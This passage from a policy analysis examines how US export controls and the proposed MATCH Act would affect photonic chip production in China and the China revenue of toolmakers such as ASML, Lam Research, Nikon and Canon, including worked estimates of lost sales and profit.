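- electron-beam machines that write fine patterns directly on a wafer (f.4), which laboratories use for photonic prototypes

All of these items need a licence for export to China on national-security grounds, and none is limited to photonics. The MOCVD entry, for instance, also covers reactors for ordinary LEDs. The reactor entries come from the Wassenaar list, so Germany, home of the leading MOCVD maker Aixtron, controls the same equipment.

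The list treats the shared tools differently. It covers a DUV scanner under 3B001 only if it can resolve 45 nm or less and meets the limit on alignment accuracy. No dry scanner can resolve features that small. Ordinary scanners, etchers, deposition tools and die bonders mostly come under 3B991, which requires no licence for an ordinary Chinese buyer. A note to that entry explicitly includes equipment used to make electro-optical devices, so US regulators have considered photonics manufacturing and left most of its equipment free of licence requirements for such buyers.

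The list also has gaps in test equipment. Each lane of the newest optical modules carries about 200 gigabits a second, which requires electrical signals above 50 GHz. Entry 3A002 covers some of the instruments engineers use at such speeds, including the best real-time oscilloscopes, but it exempts equivalent-time sampling oscilloscopes. These build up a picture of a repeating signal over many cycles and are a standard tool for testing transceivers.

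| Step | Main tools | Node or precision | Used for ordinary chips? | Licence for an ordinary Chinese buyer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOI wafer | Implanter, bonder, polisher | No node | Yes | For high-current hydrogen implanters |
| Waveguide printing | Dry DUV scanner | Roughly 90 to 180 nm | Yes | No |
| Waveguide etching | Plasma etcher | Same | Yes | Only for high-end models |
| Modulators and wiring | Implanter, deposition tools | Same | Yes | Only for certain models |
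| Germanium detectors | Epitaxial reactor | Same | Similar reactors | Yes, above a uniformity threshold |
| Laser material | MOCVD or MBE reactor | No node | LEDs and radio chips, not silicon logic | Yes |
| Laser attachment | Die bonder | About a micrometre or finer | Partly | Mostly no |
| Fibre attachment | Alignment machine | Below a micrometre | No | No entry in 3B001 |
| Testing | Optical prober, fast electrical instruments | Signals above 50 GHz | Partly | For the fastest instruments |

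The MATCH Act could tighten the controls on lasers without mentioning photonics. Reactors for indium phosphide are covered by 3B001, so under the bill's June text, license applications for them would apparently face a presumption of denial.

### Optical links and optical computing

The case for restricting photonic tools depends on what photonic chips can do, and their two main uses differ greatly. Optical links carry data between electronic chips, while optical computing uses light to do arithmetic.

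Optical links are a mass-market product. *Roadmapping the Next Generation of Silicon Photonics* (2023) reported that silicon photonic devices already numbered in the millions, mainly transceivers for data centres. In July 2026 the Taiwanese foundry UMC delivered the first mass-produced photonic wafers from its 12-inch fab in Singapore (Semiconductor Today, *SILITH receives first mass-produced silicon photonics wafers from UMC’s Singapore 12-inch fab*). The wafers are for modules that carry 1.6 terabits a second. The next step is co-packaged optics, which puts the optical parts beside the processor or network switch to shorten the electrical connection. Hsiao described it in October as nearing deployment.

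Optical links could partly offset China's lack of advanced chips. AI processors often wait for data, so a system with slower processors and faster links can sometimes outperform one with faster processors and slower links. *Controlling Light*, an analysis from about 2023 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives the example of Lightelligence's Hummingbird accelerator, which connects 28 nm electronics optically. Lightelligence claimed that Hummingbird beat competitors on certain AI tasks but did not publish the measurements.

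Researchers at Tsinghua University reported that their optical computing chip, ACCEL, was 3,000 times faster than a leading graphics processor at certain vision tasks and used 4 million times less energy. SMIC made the chip's electronic part with a decades-old 180 nm process. Light from an image first passes through a patterned plate that does much of the calculation, and the electronic part then reads the result. This design suits a fixed task such as sorting images into a few categories, which is very different from training a language model.

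Lightmatter, an American company, built something closer to a general AI processor. Its early system paired photonics made at 90 nm with 12 nm electronics, and CSIS relayed the company's claim that the system outperformed Nvidia's 7 nm A100 on some AI tasks. The optical part multiplied matrices, which accounts for over 90% of the operations in running a neural network. The memory, the control logic and the conversion between light and digital signals still needed the 12 nm electronics, which were well beyond the mature-node threshold.

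Photonic chips use light with a long wavelength, which lets fabs make them with old tools but also keeps their components large. The modulator in the 2009 laboratory process covered about 115 square micrometres. At the 7 nm node, roughly 10,000 transistors fit in that space. Optical processors partly compensate by running faster and sending several colours of light through the same component, but their components cannot shrink as transistors did.

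CSIS judged that practical optical computing could be years or decades away. Later, in 2025, Lightmatter's researchers published results in *Nature* from a photonic processor that ran standard image and language models, but the company's main commercial products are now optical links. In late 2026, optical processors still appear to be mostly prototypes and specialised accelerators.

### Chinese production lines

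Some prominent Chinese economists have described photonic chips as a way around US controls. CSIS quotes Chen Wenling, of a government-backed Beijing think tank, as saying in March 2023 that a photonic production line due that year would put China at the forefront of the field. The line was reportedly a project of the Beijing company Sintone, and its status was unclear when CSIS wrote.

*8 英寸硅光核心工艺公开 国产光子芯片研发实现降本提速* (李, 2026) describes an 8-inch (200 mm) silicon photonics pilot line in Shaanxi province that has run stably since 2025. The line covers nearly every step up to packaging, including DUV lithography, etching, ion implantation, germanium growth and metal wiring. The institute that runs it opened a separate 6-inch line for compound semiconductors in 2023, which has served more than 80 customers. The licence requirement for laser-growing equipment has therefore not kept China from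 building a compound-semiconductor line, whether the reactors came from abroad under licence or from Chinese suppliers.

The Shaanxi line mainly saves designers time. A Chinese start-up that sent a design to a foreign foundry used to pay more than 3 million yuan (about $400,000) for each attempt and wait up to 12 months. The institute estimates that its own line cuts the wait to two or three months and the cost to less than a third. It is promoting its own service, so it may overstate the savings, but faster trials matter a great deal because designers in this field learn by making chips and measuring them.

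Another Chinese company, Prinano, says it can do without DUV lithography. It stamps the pattern into a soft layer on the wafer, a method called nanoimprint. According to TechNews' *中國新創稱擺脫 DUV 依賴！靠奈米壓印生產光子晶片「成本大砍 90%」* (2026), the company announced in June that it had validated volume production of photonic chips on 8-inch wafers at a tenth of the usual cost. That is the company's own claim, and a successful validation is weak evidence of yield over months of production. The approach is plausible for photonics, though, because the features are large and a chip needs few finely aligned layers. Entry 3B001 covers imprint tools that can make features of 45 nm or less, much finer than a waveguide requires. Even if the entry were broader, a US rule would do little to restrict a machine that a Chinese company makes itself.

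### What a photonics control would amount to

If the United States restricted the shared tools only when a buyer wanted them for photonics, the supplier of a dry scanner would have to know what the fab planned to print. A fab could order the scanner for power chips and later use it for waveguides by changing the masks and the type of wafer. UMC, a general-purpose foundry, shows how easily photonics fits into an existing fab. To prevent this switch, regulators would have to restrict the scanner for every Chinese fab. That would be a mature-node control, and a broader one than the MATCH Act, whose named scanners are all immersion machines.

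Even then, the control might come too late. A rough estimate of the silicon needed for optical modules shows how few tools the industry uses. Caixin Global's *China's AI Component Powerhouse Faces Geopolitical Reckoning* (2026) expects worldwide shipments to exceed 63 million modules a year by the end of 2026. Assume that every one of them uses silicon photonics, with 50 square millimetres of photonic chip in each:

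1. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 1,400 such chips, or perhaps 1,000 good ones after losses at the edge and from defects.
2. 63 million ÷ 1,000 = 63,000 wafers a year, or about 5,250 a month.
3. At 30 exposures per wafer, that makes 1.9 million exposures a year.

Two scanners, each making 1.6 million exposures a year, could print the photonic chips for all the world's modules. The chip area per module is a guess, but even if it were four times as large, five scanners would be enough. China received about 90 immersion scanners in 2024 alone, and photonics can also use dry scanners. A ban on new scanners would hardly limit Chinese production of optical links unless the machines already installed stopped working.

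A control on the special tools would cost much less, since few companies make them and ordinary fabs don't buy them. It would also leave production of the waveguides, modulators and wiring unrestricted. The best target is probably the reactors used to make laser material. These are already on the control list, so the available change is a stricter licensing policy. The effect would be indirect, because Chinese module makers can buy finished lasers. Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026) reports that the two largest Chinese module makers get lasers and optical chips from the American companies Lumentum and Coherent and from Japan's Mitsubishi Electric. They also depend on the American companies Broadcom and Marvell for the signal-processing chips inside each module. Washington could put pressure on Chinese module makers much faster by restricting those components than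 by restricting any photonic tool, but this could also hurt Western data centres, which buy the finished modules.

### The transceiver trade

This dependence is a drawback that controls on car-chip tools would not have. At an assumed average price of $500, 63 million modules would be worth about $32 billion a year. Chinese companies account for nearly two-thirds of units and about 60% of revenue, according to Counterpoint Research. Innolight, the largest, has about 27% of revenue, followed by Coherent with 17%. The market for the fastest modules is more concentrated. Caixin Global reports that Innolight and another Chinese company, Eoptolink, together have over 60% of the market for modules that carry 800 gigabits a second or more.

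Counterpoint Research expects that Western suppliers could not replace the two companies' volume within 12 to 24 months, because they lack the cleanrooms and automated packaging lines. TrendForce estimates that Chinese suppliers serving North America have about 46% of the world's module manufacturing capacity in 2026. Almost nobody makes transceivers in volume in the United States, according to a source quoted in Fierce Network's *Proposed U.S. ban on Chinese optical transceivers threatens AI data center boom*. A data centre short of these modules may have to leave far more expensive AI processors idle.

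US officials have been weighing these costs in a separate dispute over imports. In August, Reuters' *Trump administration drafting ban on Chinese data center devices, sources say* (2026) reported that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, was drafting a ban on new models of Chinese transceiver, partly over fears that they could be used to steal data. The FCC left the transceivers out when it updated its equipment rules soon afterwards, according to *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs* (Lee and Cheng, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft lobbies against potential ban on Chinese optical networking gear* reported that the wider ban was still under consideration on 10 November and that Microsoft was among the companies lobbying against it.

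Tool controls would affect this trade more slowly than an import ban, and by different amounts at each stage of production. Restrictions on scanners and etchers might do little, since module makers can order photonic chips from foundries outside China. Innolight, for example, has worked with Tower Semiconductor of Israel. Restrictions on bonding, alignment and test equipment would more directly affect the work that Chinese companies do best and that Western customers buy from them. Counterpoint Research estimates that more than 90% of leading Chinese module makers' revenue from the fastest modules comes from overseas, mainly from US cloud companies. Those customers would bear much of any shortage unless the suppliers moved the work to their existing factories in Thailand.

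## How much of the toolmakers' revenue comes from China, and how much would they lose?

Few of the tools that Chinese fabs buy are for photonics, so toolmakers would mostly lose sales of other chipmaking tools, for which China has been their largest market. The House Select Committee on the CCP obtained sales data from the five largest toolmakers and found that their combined revenue from China was $38 billion in 2024, which was 39% of their worldwide revenue and 66% more than they made there in 2022.

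These figures imply that their Chinese revenue in 2022 was about $23 billion, a quarter of the total. Revenue from the rest of the world must have fallen over the same two years, from roughly $69 billion to $59 billion. Memory makers had cut their spending after the pandemic boom, and a weaker yen reduced Tokyo Electron's sales in dollar terms. Growth in China more than made up for this decline, so part of China's value to the toolmakers was that Chinese customers kept buying when others cut back.

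### Each company's share

The committee's findings on restricted customers allow estimates of individual companies' Chinese revenue. The committee counts a company as restricted if it was on the Entity List or on either of two other US lists of Chinese military-linked companies. Lam Research's sales to companies restricted by February 2025 made up 25% of its worldwide revenue in 2024 and 59% of its Chinese revenue, so China provided about 42% of its worldwide revenue, up from about 26% a year earlier. Similar arithmetic puts Tokyo Electron's Chinese revenue at about $5.8 billion. ASML's was about $11 billion, which leaves some $15 billion for Applied Materials and KLA together.

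The share fell at all five companies in the following year:

| Company | Fiscal year ends | China's share, fiscal 2024 | China's share, fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | October | 37% | 30% |
| Lam Research | June | 42% | 34% |
| KLA | June | 43% | 33% |
| Tokyo Electron | March | 44% | Just over 40% |
| ASML | December | 36% | About 29% |

Press reports often give China a higher share of ASML's sales than the table does because they count only machines and leave out servicing. On that measure, China's share was 49% in the first half of 2024, 41% for the whole year and 33% in 2025, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *ASML* (2026). The table's 29% is Bank of America's estimate for all sales, reported in Investing.com's *What is MATCH Act and what it means for ASML?* (2026). ASML expects China to provide about 20% of all its sales in 2026, so the like-for-like fall is from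 29% to 20%, not from 33%. Pascoe's *JP Morgan analysts say US law will cut ASML revenue by 10%* (2026) puts the current share at around half, but that was last true in early 2024, and only for machine sales.

### The stockpiling peak

CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, published in late 2024, argues that Chinese fabs bought many of these machines before they needed them because they expected tighter rules. In July 2024, the heads of ASML and ASM, a Dutch maker of deposition tools, told investors that Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" what they had already bought. CSIS infers that many tools had not been installed yet. A Lam Research executive described similar stockpiling in August.

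A loss estimate based on 2024 sales would therefore be too high, because some of that revenue really belongs to later years. But forecasts of a sharp fall have so far been too pessimistic. In 2024 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expected China to provide a little over 25% of machine sales in 2025, and the result was 33%. In October 2025 he expected Chinese sales to decline significantly in 2026, as ICT Business' *ASML Expects Significant Sales Drop in China* reported. The share did fall, but the amount barely changed:

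| | All ASML sales | China's share | Sales in China | Sales elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | €28.3 billion | 36% | €10.2 billion | €18.1 billion |
| 2025 | About €32.5 billion | 29% | €9.4 billion | €23.1 billion |
| 2026 (expected) | €44–45 billion | 20% | €8.9 billion | €35.6 billion |

ASML's sales in China are on course to fall by only about 5% in 2026, while its sales elsewhere grow by more than half. In July its finance chief, Roger Dassen, kept his forecast for China's share of sales at about 20%. The company had raised its overall sales forecast, so it now expects to sell more in China than it did before. 钛媒体's *阿斯麦CFO：2026年中国大陆市场销售额占比预计维持在20%左右* reports him as saying that the extra demand came mainly from makers of logic chips for China's home market.

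### Mature and advanced, machines and servicing

The toolmakers' accounts do not separate Chinese sales for mature nodes from those for advanced ones, so the split has to be estimated from who the buyers were. In 2024 the five toolmakers made about $5 billion, or 13% of their Chinese revenue, from selling equipment to Chinese companies that were already restricted. The rest came from nominally mature-node fabs, foreign-owned plants and companies that Washington restricted later. The last group was large, since companies restricted by February 2025 had provided 45% of Chinese revenue at four of the five toolmakers over the previous three years. That 45% includes some mature-node sales, such as equipment for SMIC's older lines. Mature-node production probably accounts for at least half of the toolmakers' Chinese business.

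China bought 59% of the lithography machines ASML sold in 2024 but provided only 36% of its revenue, because Chinese fabs buy only the cheaper DUV models. China's share of ASML's immersion scanners rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024, and its share of the dry machines rose from 36% to 64%.

Servicing made up about 13% of ASML's Chinese sales in 2024. ASML sold about €8.9 billion of machines in China that year (41% of its €21.8 billion in machine sales worldwide), out of total Chinese sales of €10.2 billion. The remaining €1.3 billion or so was mostly maintenance, parts and upgrades. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) gives a similar figure, $1–1.5 billion, as the usual estimate of service revenue at risk. Worldwide, servicing made up 28% of sales in the third quarter of 2026, based on the results in 金融界's *ASML三季度净销售额创单季新高* (2026). Chinese fabs have no EUV scanners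 to maintain, and other customers have been buying many upgrades that make their machines faster.

Servicing income is steadier than machine sales because it continues when fabs stop expanding. It is also harder to replace. If ASML cannot sell a scanner in Shanghai, it may be able to sell it in Taiwan instead, but it cannot transfer the maintenance contract for a scanner already installed in Shanghai.

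### Who loses depends on the rule

The MATCH Act would affect some of the five companies much more than others. Its restrictions on particular buyers are mostly ones that American toolmakers already face and that the bill would extend to foreign toolmakers. In 2024 Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA together sold $786 million of equipment to Chinese companies that were restricted at the time. Tokyo Electron sold them $1.23 billion and ASML $2.98 billion. The ban on immersion scanners would affect ASML and, to a much smaller extent, Nikon. American toolmakers might gain if the bill stopped Tokyo Electron from selling to customers that the American companies have had to give up. But any fab that shrank because it couldn't get scanners would also buy fewer American tools.

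The committee's proposed rule for 300 mm equipment would cost far more because it would cover most of the $38 billion, including the etching, deposition and inspection tools that the American companies still sell to ordinary Chinese fabs.

Toolmakers' past losses from entity-based controls are a poor guide to their losses under either proposal. Lam earned $3.7 billion in 2024 from Chinese companies that were restricted by February 2025, many of them added in December 2024. Yet its worldwide revenue rose from $14.9 billion in fiscal 2024 to $18.4 billion in fiscal 2025, and its Chinese revenue stayed just above $6 billion. This is not a clean test, because only half of fiscal 2025 came after the December listings and some of the restrictions did not affect tool sales. But other Chinese buyers had replaced restricted ones before. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to Chinese companies that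 were already restricted fell by about $900 million, while its sales to others that Washington restricted later rose by about $2 billion. A country-wide control would prevent this substitution, so toolmakers would have to find any replacement sales outside China.

### Would the demand move elsewhere?

Toolmakers' executives have said that demand lost in China would move elsewhere. Peter Wennink, then head of ASML, said that if China were shut out of further growth, "the fabs would be built somewhere else". He expected a "temporary hiccup" and little change to the outlook for 2030. KLA's chief executive, Rick Wallace, said that customers who chose not to invest in China would invest wherever they could. In July 2024 Dassen told analysts that ASML based its sales forecasts on global wafer demand and had no "specific China element" in its models.

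Dassen now opposes the MATCH Act. In October 2026 he told reporters that it would speed up China's development of competing technology (Zhang 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, citing Reuters). That doesn't contradict what he said in 2024, because world demand for wafers could stay the same while a Chinese competitor took a larger share of it. Both statements served the company's interests, though. The 2024 statement reassured investors that controls would do little harm, and the 2026 one came while Congress was deciding whether to impose more.

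The earlier argument holds for chips that buyers need no matter who makes them. If carmakers need a certain number of microcontrollers and Chinese fabs cannot expand, fabs in Taiwan, Europe or the United States have a reason to expand instead. Limiting the growth of Chinese capacity would also ease the fear of overcapacity, which CSIS notes has made foreign chipmakers wary of investing in older nodes.

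Some of the demand would still disappear. China is building fabs partly to replace imports, so it sometimes adds capacity the world already has, and nobody would rebuild that capacity elsewhere. Nobody would replace the purchases made for stockpiles either. Private companies also run their fabs fuller than state-backed ones do, so they need fewer machines to make the same number of chips. Because a new fab takes years to plan and build, toolmakers would lose the Chinese sales well before most of the replacement orders arrived.

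### How far AI demand fills the gap

The growth in ASML's sales outside China in 2026, about €12.5 billion, is larger than its entire Chinese business. This growth makes a loss in China easier to survive but doesn't by itself make the loss smaller, because ASML would have had most of the growth even without losing Chinese sales. AI demand replaces a lost Chinese sale only if the machine goes to another customer who would otherwise have had to wait for one.

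Such customers exist at present. ASML said in October that its planned capacity would fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028 (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*). But much of the shortage is in EUV. KSL's *ASML examining ways it can make more than 110 EUV tools* reported in September that the company had nearly sold out of EUV scanners for 2027. A cancelled Chinese order for an immersion scanner does not give ASML another EUV scanner to sell, because the two machines use different optics and light sources.

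Immersion scanners are also in demand, because AI processors and memory need them for many of their layers. ASML (2026) reported in July that it could make around 130 in 2026, planned to add 30% for 2027 and was considering another 30% for 2028. That would bring capacity to about 170 and then 220 a year. If Chinese fabs buy about 65 a year, a ban would free up that many, which is more than two-thirds of the 90 or so extra machines that ASML might need by 2028. Some would go to customers who would otherwise have waited. The rest would let ASML expand its factories less, which would save investment but not replace the lost sales.

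### A worked example

A rough estimate for ASML can put these effects together. It uses expected sales for 2026 and the June text of the bill.

1. **Chinese sales.** 20% of €44.5 billion is €8.9 billion. If servicing is still about €1.3 billion, machines account for €7.6 billion.
2. **Machines covered.** At an assumed €70 million each, the 90 or so immersion scanners that China bought in 2024 cost €6.3 billion, or 70% of its spending on ASML machines. That was a year of heavy stockpiling, so 60% is a more cautious figure for 2026. It gives €4.6 billion, or about 65 scanners.
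3. **Less sales that Chinese rivals would take anyway.** At 10%, this leaves €4.1 billion.
4. **Less sales remade elsewhere.** If other customers buy half of the remaining machines, the loss is €2.1 billion.
5. **Plus lost servicing.** If US officials refuse licences for half of the work, this adds about €0.65 billion and brings the total to €2.7 billion, or 6% of sales.
6. **Times profit margin.** ASML expects a gross margin (the share of sales left after production costs) of about 56%. The lost profit is therefore about €1.5 billion a year.

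Gross margin is the right measure here because research and office costs would continue after the sales stopped. ASML's operating profit after those costs should be about €18.5 billion in 2026, so the loss would be about 8% of that.

The 10% deduction for Chinese rivals is a guess about the next two or three years. According to 财新网's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026), Fouquet sees no competitive threat from Chinese lithography companies because they have made little progress and lack motivation. Analysts quoted in Liu's *China’s DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (2026) also thought ASML's lead was safe unless the United States intervened. If Fouquet and the analysts are right, ASML would have kept nearly all of these sales without a ban, and the deduction should be small. It should be larger for etching and cleaning tools, since Chinese toolmakers already compete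 there and Beijing presses fabs to buy from them.

Varying the assumptions gives a wide range:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner sales Chinese rivals would take anyway | 20% | 10% | None |
| Remaining scanner sales remade elsewhere | 90% | 50% | None |
| Servicing lost | 25% | 50% | All |
| Lost revenue | €0.7 billion | €2.7 billion | €5.9 billion |
| As a share of all sales | 2% | 6% | 13% |
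| Lost profit | €0.4 billion | €1.5 billion | €3.3 billion |
| As a share of operating profit | 2% | 8% | 18% |

The result depends mostly on the share of scanners that other buyers would take. In the middle case, changing that share by ten percentage points changes revenue by about €0.4 billion. The high case is closest to the first year of a ban in a weak market, and the low case to a ban during a shortage of immersion scanners.

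### The published estimates

The largest published figure for sales at risk is up to $9 billion. It comes from IO+'s summary of an article in the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*, and it seems to be ASML's whole Chinese business. In April ASML (2026) forecast sales of €36–40 billion for the year. A fifth of the midpoint is €7.6 billion, or close to $9 billion at that month's exchange rate. ASML would lose that much only if it had to leave China altogether, which the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, has said could happen. The June text alone would not require this, because ASML could still sell dry scanners to ordinary Chinese fabs.

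Bank of America estimated in April that a full ban on immersion scanners and their servicing would cut ASML's revenue by 14–15% and its operating profit by 16–17%. These figures assume that stronger demand elsewhere would offset none of the loss. They are close to the high case above, which makes the same assumption.

JPMorgan's newer estimate is that ASML's 2028 revenue would be 10% lower than it would otherwise be. Pascoe adds that earnings per share would fall by about 12%. In the worst case, ASML would lose half of its Chinese servicing revenue from immersion machines and about a third of Chinese demand for another group of tools. Nieuws.nl's *Analisten* (2026) describes these tools as advanced, but Pascoe and 中财网's *摩根大通警示：Match Act或致ASML2028营收降10%* (2026) both describe them as less advanced. The second description makes more sense, because a fab that cannot get immersion scanners for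 its finest layers may cancel the whole line, including the dry scanners for the coarser layers. The worked example leaves out this effect. Losing a third of China's spending on ASML's other machines, about €1 billion, would raise the loss in the high case to just over 15% of sales.

Both banks' estimates imply that ASML would lose about half of its Chinese business. Bank of America's 14–15% is about half of the 29% of sales that China provided in 2025, and JPMorgan's 10% is half of the current 20%. JPMorgan's number may be lower mostly because sales elsewhere have grown so fast. The comparison is rough, since JPMorgan's figure is for 2028 and China's share could change again by then.

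Investors have treated a loss of this size as unwelcome but manageable. ASML's shares fell about 4% when the bill appeared in April, according to Parameter. It also reported an earlier JPMorgan estimate that earnings per share could drop by up to 10%. When JPMorgan published its November estimate, it still advised clients to hold more ASML shares than usual, and the price rose 3% that day.

Applied Materials' $600 million estimate covers only the new rule on affiliates of listed companies. In October 2025 the company told investors that the rule would reduce its revenue by about $110 million in that quarter and $600 million, or about 2% of annual sales, in the following fiscal year. The rule was suspended that November, so most of the expected loss did not occur. The figure is a rough guide to what a modest extension of entity-based controls would cost one American company, but it is of little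 use for estimating the cost of a country-wide ban.

### Does lost revenue cut research?

Opponents of controls argue that Chinese sales help pay for toolmakers' heavy spending on research, so with less revenue they would do less research, and American and allied companies would eventually lose their lead. CSIS responds that selling nuclear submarines to China would also bring in money for research, but nobody thinks it would extend America's lead in submarines, because China would learn far more from taking them apart than America would from the extra research. The analogy is useful on reverse engineering but weak on funding, because governments pay for submarine research directly, while toolmakers fund their research from sales.

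The toolmakers' research spending has grown since the first big controls. Between 2022 and 2025, it rose from about $2.8 billion to $3.6 billion a year at Applied Materials, from $1.6 billion to $2.1 billion at Lam Research and from €3.3 billion to €4.7 billion at ASML. The controls so far have not forced the companies to cut research spending. But their Chinese sales were rising for most of that time, so these figures don't show what would happen if they lost the Chinese market.

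ASML's results for 2026 are a slightly better test of whether research spending follows sales. The company expected to spend around €1.2 billion on research in both the last quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, although it expected sales to be about a fifth higher in the later quarter. Its research budget did not follow sales closely over this period, perhaps because the supply of engineers and worthwhile projects limits it more than cash does.

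ASML could also cut other spending before it cut research. It bought back €1.1 billion of its own shares in the second quarter of 2026, nearly as much as it spends on research in a quarter. A loss of €1.5 billion a year would equal about four months of buybacks at that rate. If ASML instead held research at its current 11% or so of sales, the middle case would reduce its research budget by about €0.3 billion, or 6%. That is probably the largest cut a company in ASML's present position would make, unless it lost much more revenue than in the middle case.

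The risk would be greater in a downturn. Between 2022 and 2024, when sales outside China fell by some $10 billion, Chinese orders let toolmakers keep spending on research. Without those orders, the next downturn could force real cuts to research. A smaller market might also change what the companies work on. Without Chinese customers for its dry scanners, ASML would have less reason to improve the machines that make car and industrial chips.

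So far controls have had a clearer effect on where American companies build their tools. CSIS compared the Chinese equipment sales of Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA with US equipment exports to China. In 2016 sales were 1.1 times exports, so nearly all the equipment shipped from the United States. The ratio rose to 1.5 in 2020 and 3.1 in 2024, so about two-thirds of the equipment now comes from other countries. Industry sources told CSIS that much of the shift began as a legal way to avoid rules that applied only to goods shipped from the United States. Lower costs probably contributed too. Applied Materials and KLA have expanded in Singapore, and Lam's largest factory is in Malaysia. The companies kept the revenue, but some manufacturing jobs and parts orders moved abroad.

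## What would suppliers, chip buyers and research laboratories pay?

A toolmaker that sells fewer machines buys fewer parts, so some of ASML's loss would pass to its suppliers. The German optics company Zeiss makes the lenses for ASML's scanners. Trumpf, also German, makes the lasers that drive the light source in EUV machines. The light sources in DUV scanners come from Cymer, a Californian company that ASML has owned since 2013, or from Gigaphoton in Japan.

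ASML's accounts suggest a rough limit on the suppliers' combined loss. At a gross margin of 56%, ASML spends about 44 cents of each euro of sales on production. In the middle case of the worked example above, it loses €2.1 billion of scanner sales a year, so its production spending would fall by about €0.9 billion. In the high case, it would fall by about €2 billion.

Zeiss would probably bear the largest share of the suppliers' costs, because it makes the lens, one of the most expensive parts of a scanner. It has warned that the US measures would burden European high-tech firms disproportionately and could disrupt supply chains, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which cites Politico. The burden may be lighter than this warning suggests for the next year or two, because other customers want more immersion scanners than ASML can make.

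Trumpf would lose little from a ban on immersion scanners, since its lasers go into EUV machines that China already cannot buy. But it also makes power generators for etching and deposition tools. The June text of the MATCH Act, offered in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require officials to consider controlling some of these generators, along with the electrostatic chucks that hold a wafer in place. Makers of such parts could lose Chinese customers even if no Western toolmaker lost an order.

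Light sources also bring in money after the sale because their laser chambers wear out and need regular replacement. ASML's servicing revenue already includes Cymer's share of this income, but Gigaphoton's share would be an additional loss.

American suppliers could also lose business if ASML replaced their parts to escape US jurisdiction. Suri (2026), in *The US' Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms*, an analysis for the consultancy Capstone, expects this to be extremely hard. Even if ASML succeeded in replacing the parts, its tools might remain under US jurisdiction, because the June text, like the December 2024 rule, treats the presence of a chip as enough.

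### Canon and Nikon

Canon and Nikon depend on older lithography, but the MATCH Act names few of the machines they sell. Nikon's *Reference Data* gives these unit sales, which include refurbished machines:

| Nikon chip lithography tools | Year to March 2024 | Year to March 2026 | Year to March 2027 (forecast) | Named in the June text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 365 nm light (i-line) and similar | 23 | 20 | 17 | No |
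| 248 nm light | 4 | 4 | 2 | No |
| 193 nm light, dry | 8 | 3 | 7 | No |
| 193 nm light, immersion | 11 | 0 | 3 | Yes |

Nikon sold no immersion scanners in its last fiscal year, so a ban would mainly reduce its future sales. Nikon's *Q&A of Financial Results for the Year Ended March 31, 2026* (2026) names its dry and immersion 193 nm machines as the main source of earnings growth in the short to medium term. *Nikon aims to win back ArF litho business* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that its chief executive has said orders from major chipmakers are near and that Nikon can undercut ASML on price. A ban could also hurt this plan outside China, because ASML would have about 65 more immersion scanners a year to offer the same customers.

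China provided 25% of Nikon's revenue in the year to March 2026, or ¥170 billion, but that figure includes sales of cameras, microscopes and machines for making display panels. Nikon's precision-equipment division, which makes the lithography tools, earned only ¥167 billion worldwide.

Canon expects to ship 238 lithography tools in 2026, according to its *First Quarter 2026 Results* (2026). These tools use 365 nm and 248 nm light or nanoimprint, so a ban on immersion scanners would not affect them directly, but a rule on all 300 mm equipment would affect some. Canon's optical equipment, which includes these tools, brought in ¥256 billion in 2025 (Canon, 2026), about 5.5% of group sales. If a third of that came from China, which is only an assumption, losing those sales would reduce Canon's total sales by about 2%. Profit would fall by a larger percentage, because Canon's industrial business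 has a margin of about 17%, compared with 10% for the group.

Canon and Nikon may lose Chinese sales even without new controls. TrendForce (2026) cites reports that Chinese chipmakers must now buy more than half of the equipment for new lines from domestic suppliers, with a target of around 70% for mature processes by 2027. An estimate of what controls cost Canon and Nikon should exclude the sales they would lose to this policy anyway.

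### Foreign-owned fabs in China

Samsung makes NAND flash in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian, at a plant it bought from Intel. TSMC makes older logic chips in Nanjing. These fabs need American tools, and the October 2022 rule would have cut off their supply. BIS gave the two Korean companies a waiver that autumn and made the arrangement more durable a year later (Export Compliance Daily, 2025).

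The 2023 arrangement used "validated end-user" status, a standing permission that lets suppliers ship approved items to a named site without a licence for each shipment. BIS withdrew it from the Korean-owned fabs effective 31 December 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that TSMC's Nanjing site would lose it too. Just before the deadline, the US government gave Samsung and SK Hynix licences covering 2026, according to The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*. IBS Electronics, an electronics distributor, relays a Reuters report that TSMC also received one.

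The paperwork costs little. In *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security expected 1,000 extra licence applications a year, at about half an hour each, or 495 hours a year. Uncertainty costs much more, because a company plans a fab over many years but now gets permission for only one year at a time.

SK Hynix built a cleanroom at its plant in Dalian in 2023 and wants to fill it with tools. The Commerce Department has said that it will not license equipment to expand or upgrade Chinese fabs, and the two sides disagree over whether filling an empty room counts as expansion. TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that by early November 2026 the department had neither approved nor formally refused a licence for the tools, and that the company was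 still negotiating a separate one to maintain the plant in 2027. SK Hynix argues that more output from Dalian would help pay for two fabs in New York that would cost about $45 billion. This argument is partly a bargaining position, but it means that a control on a Chinese site could also delay investment in the United States.

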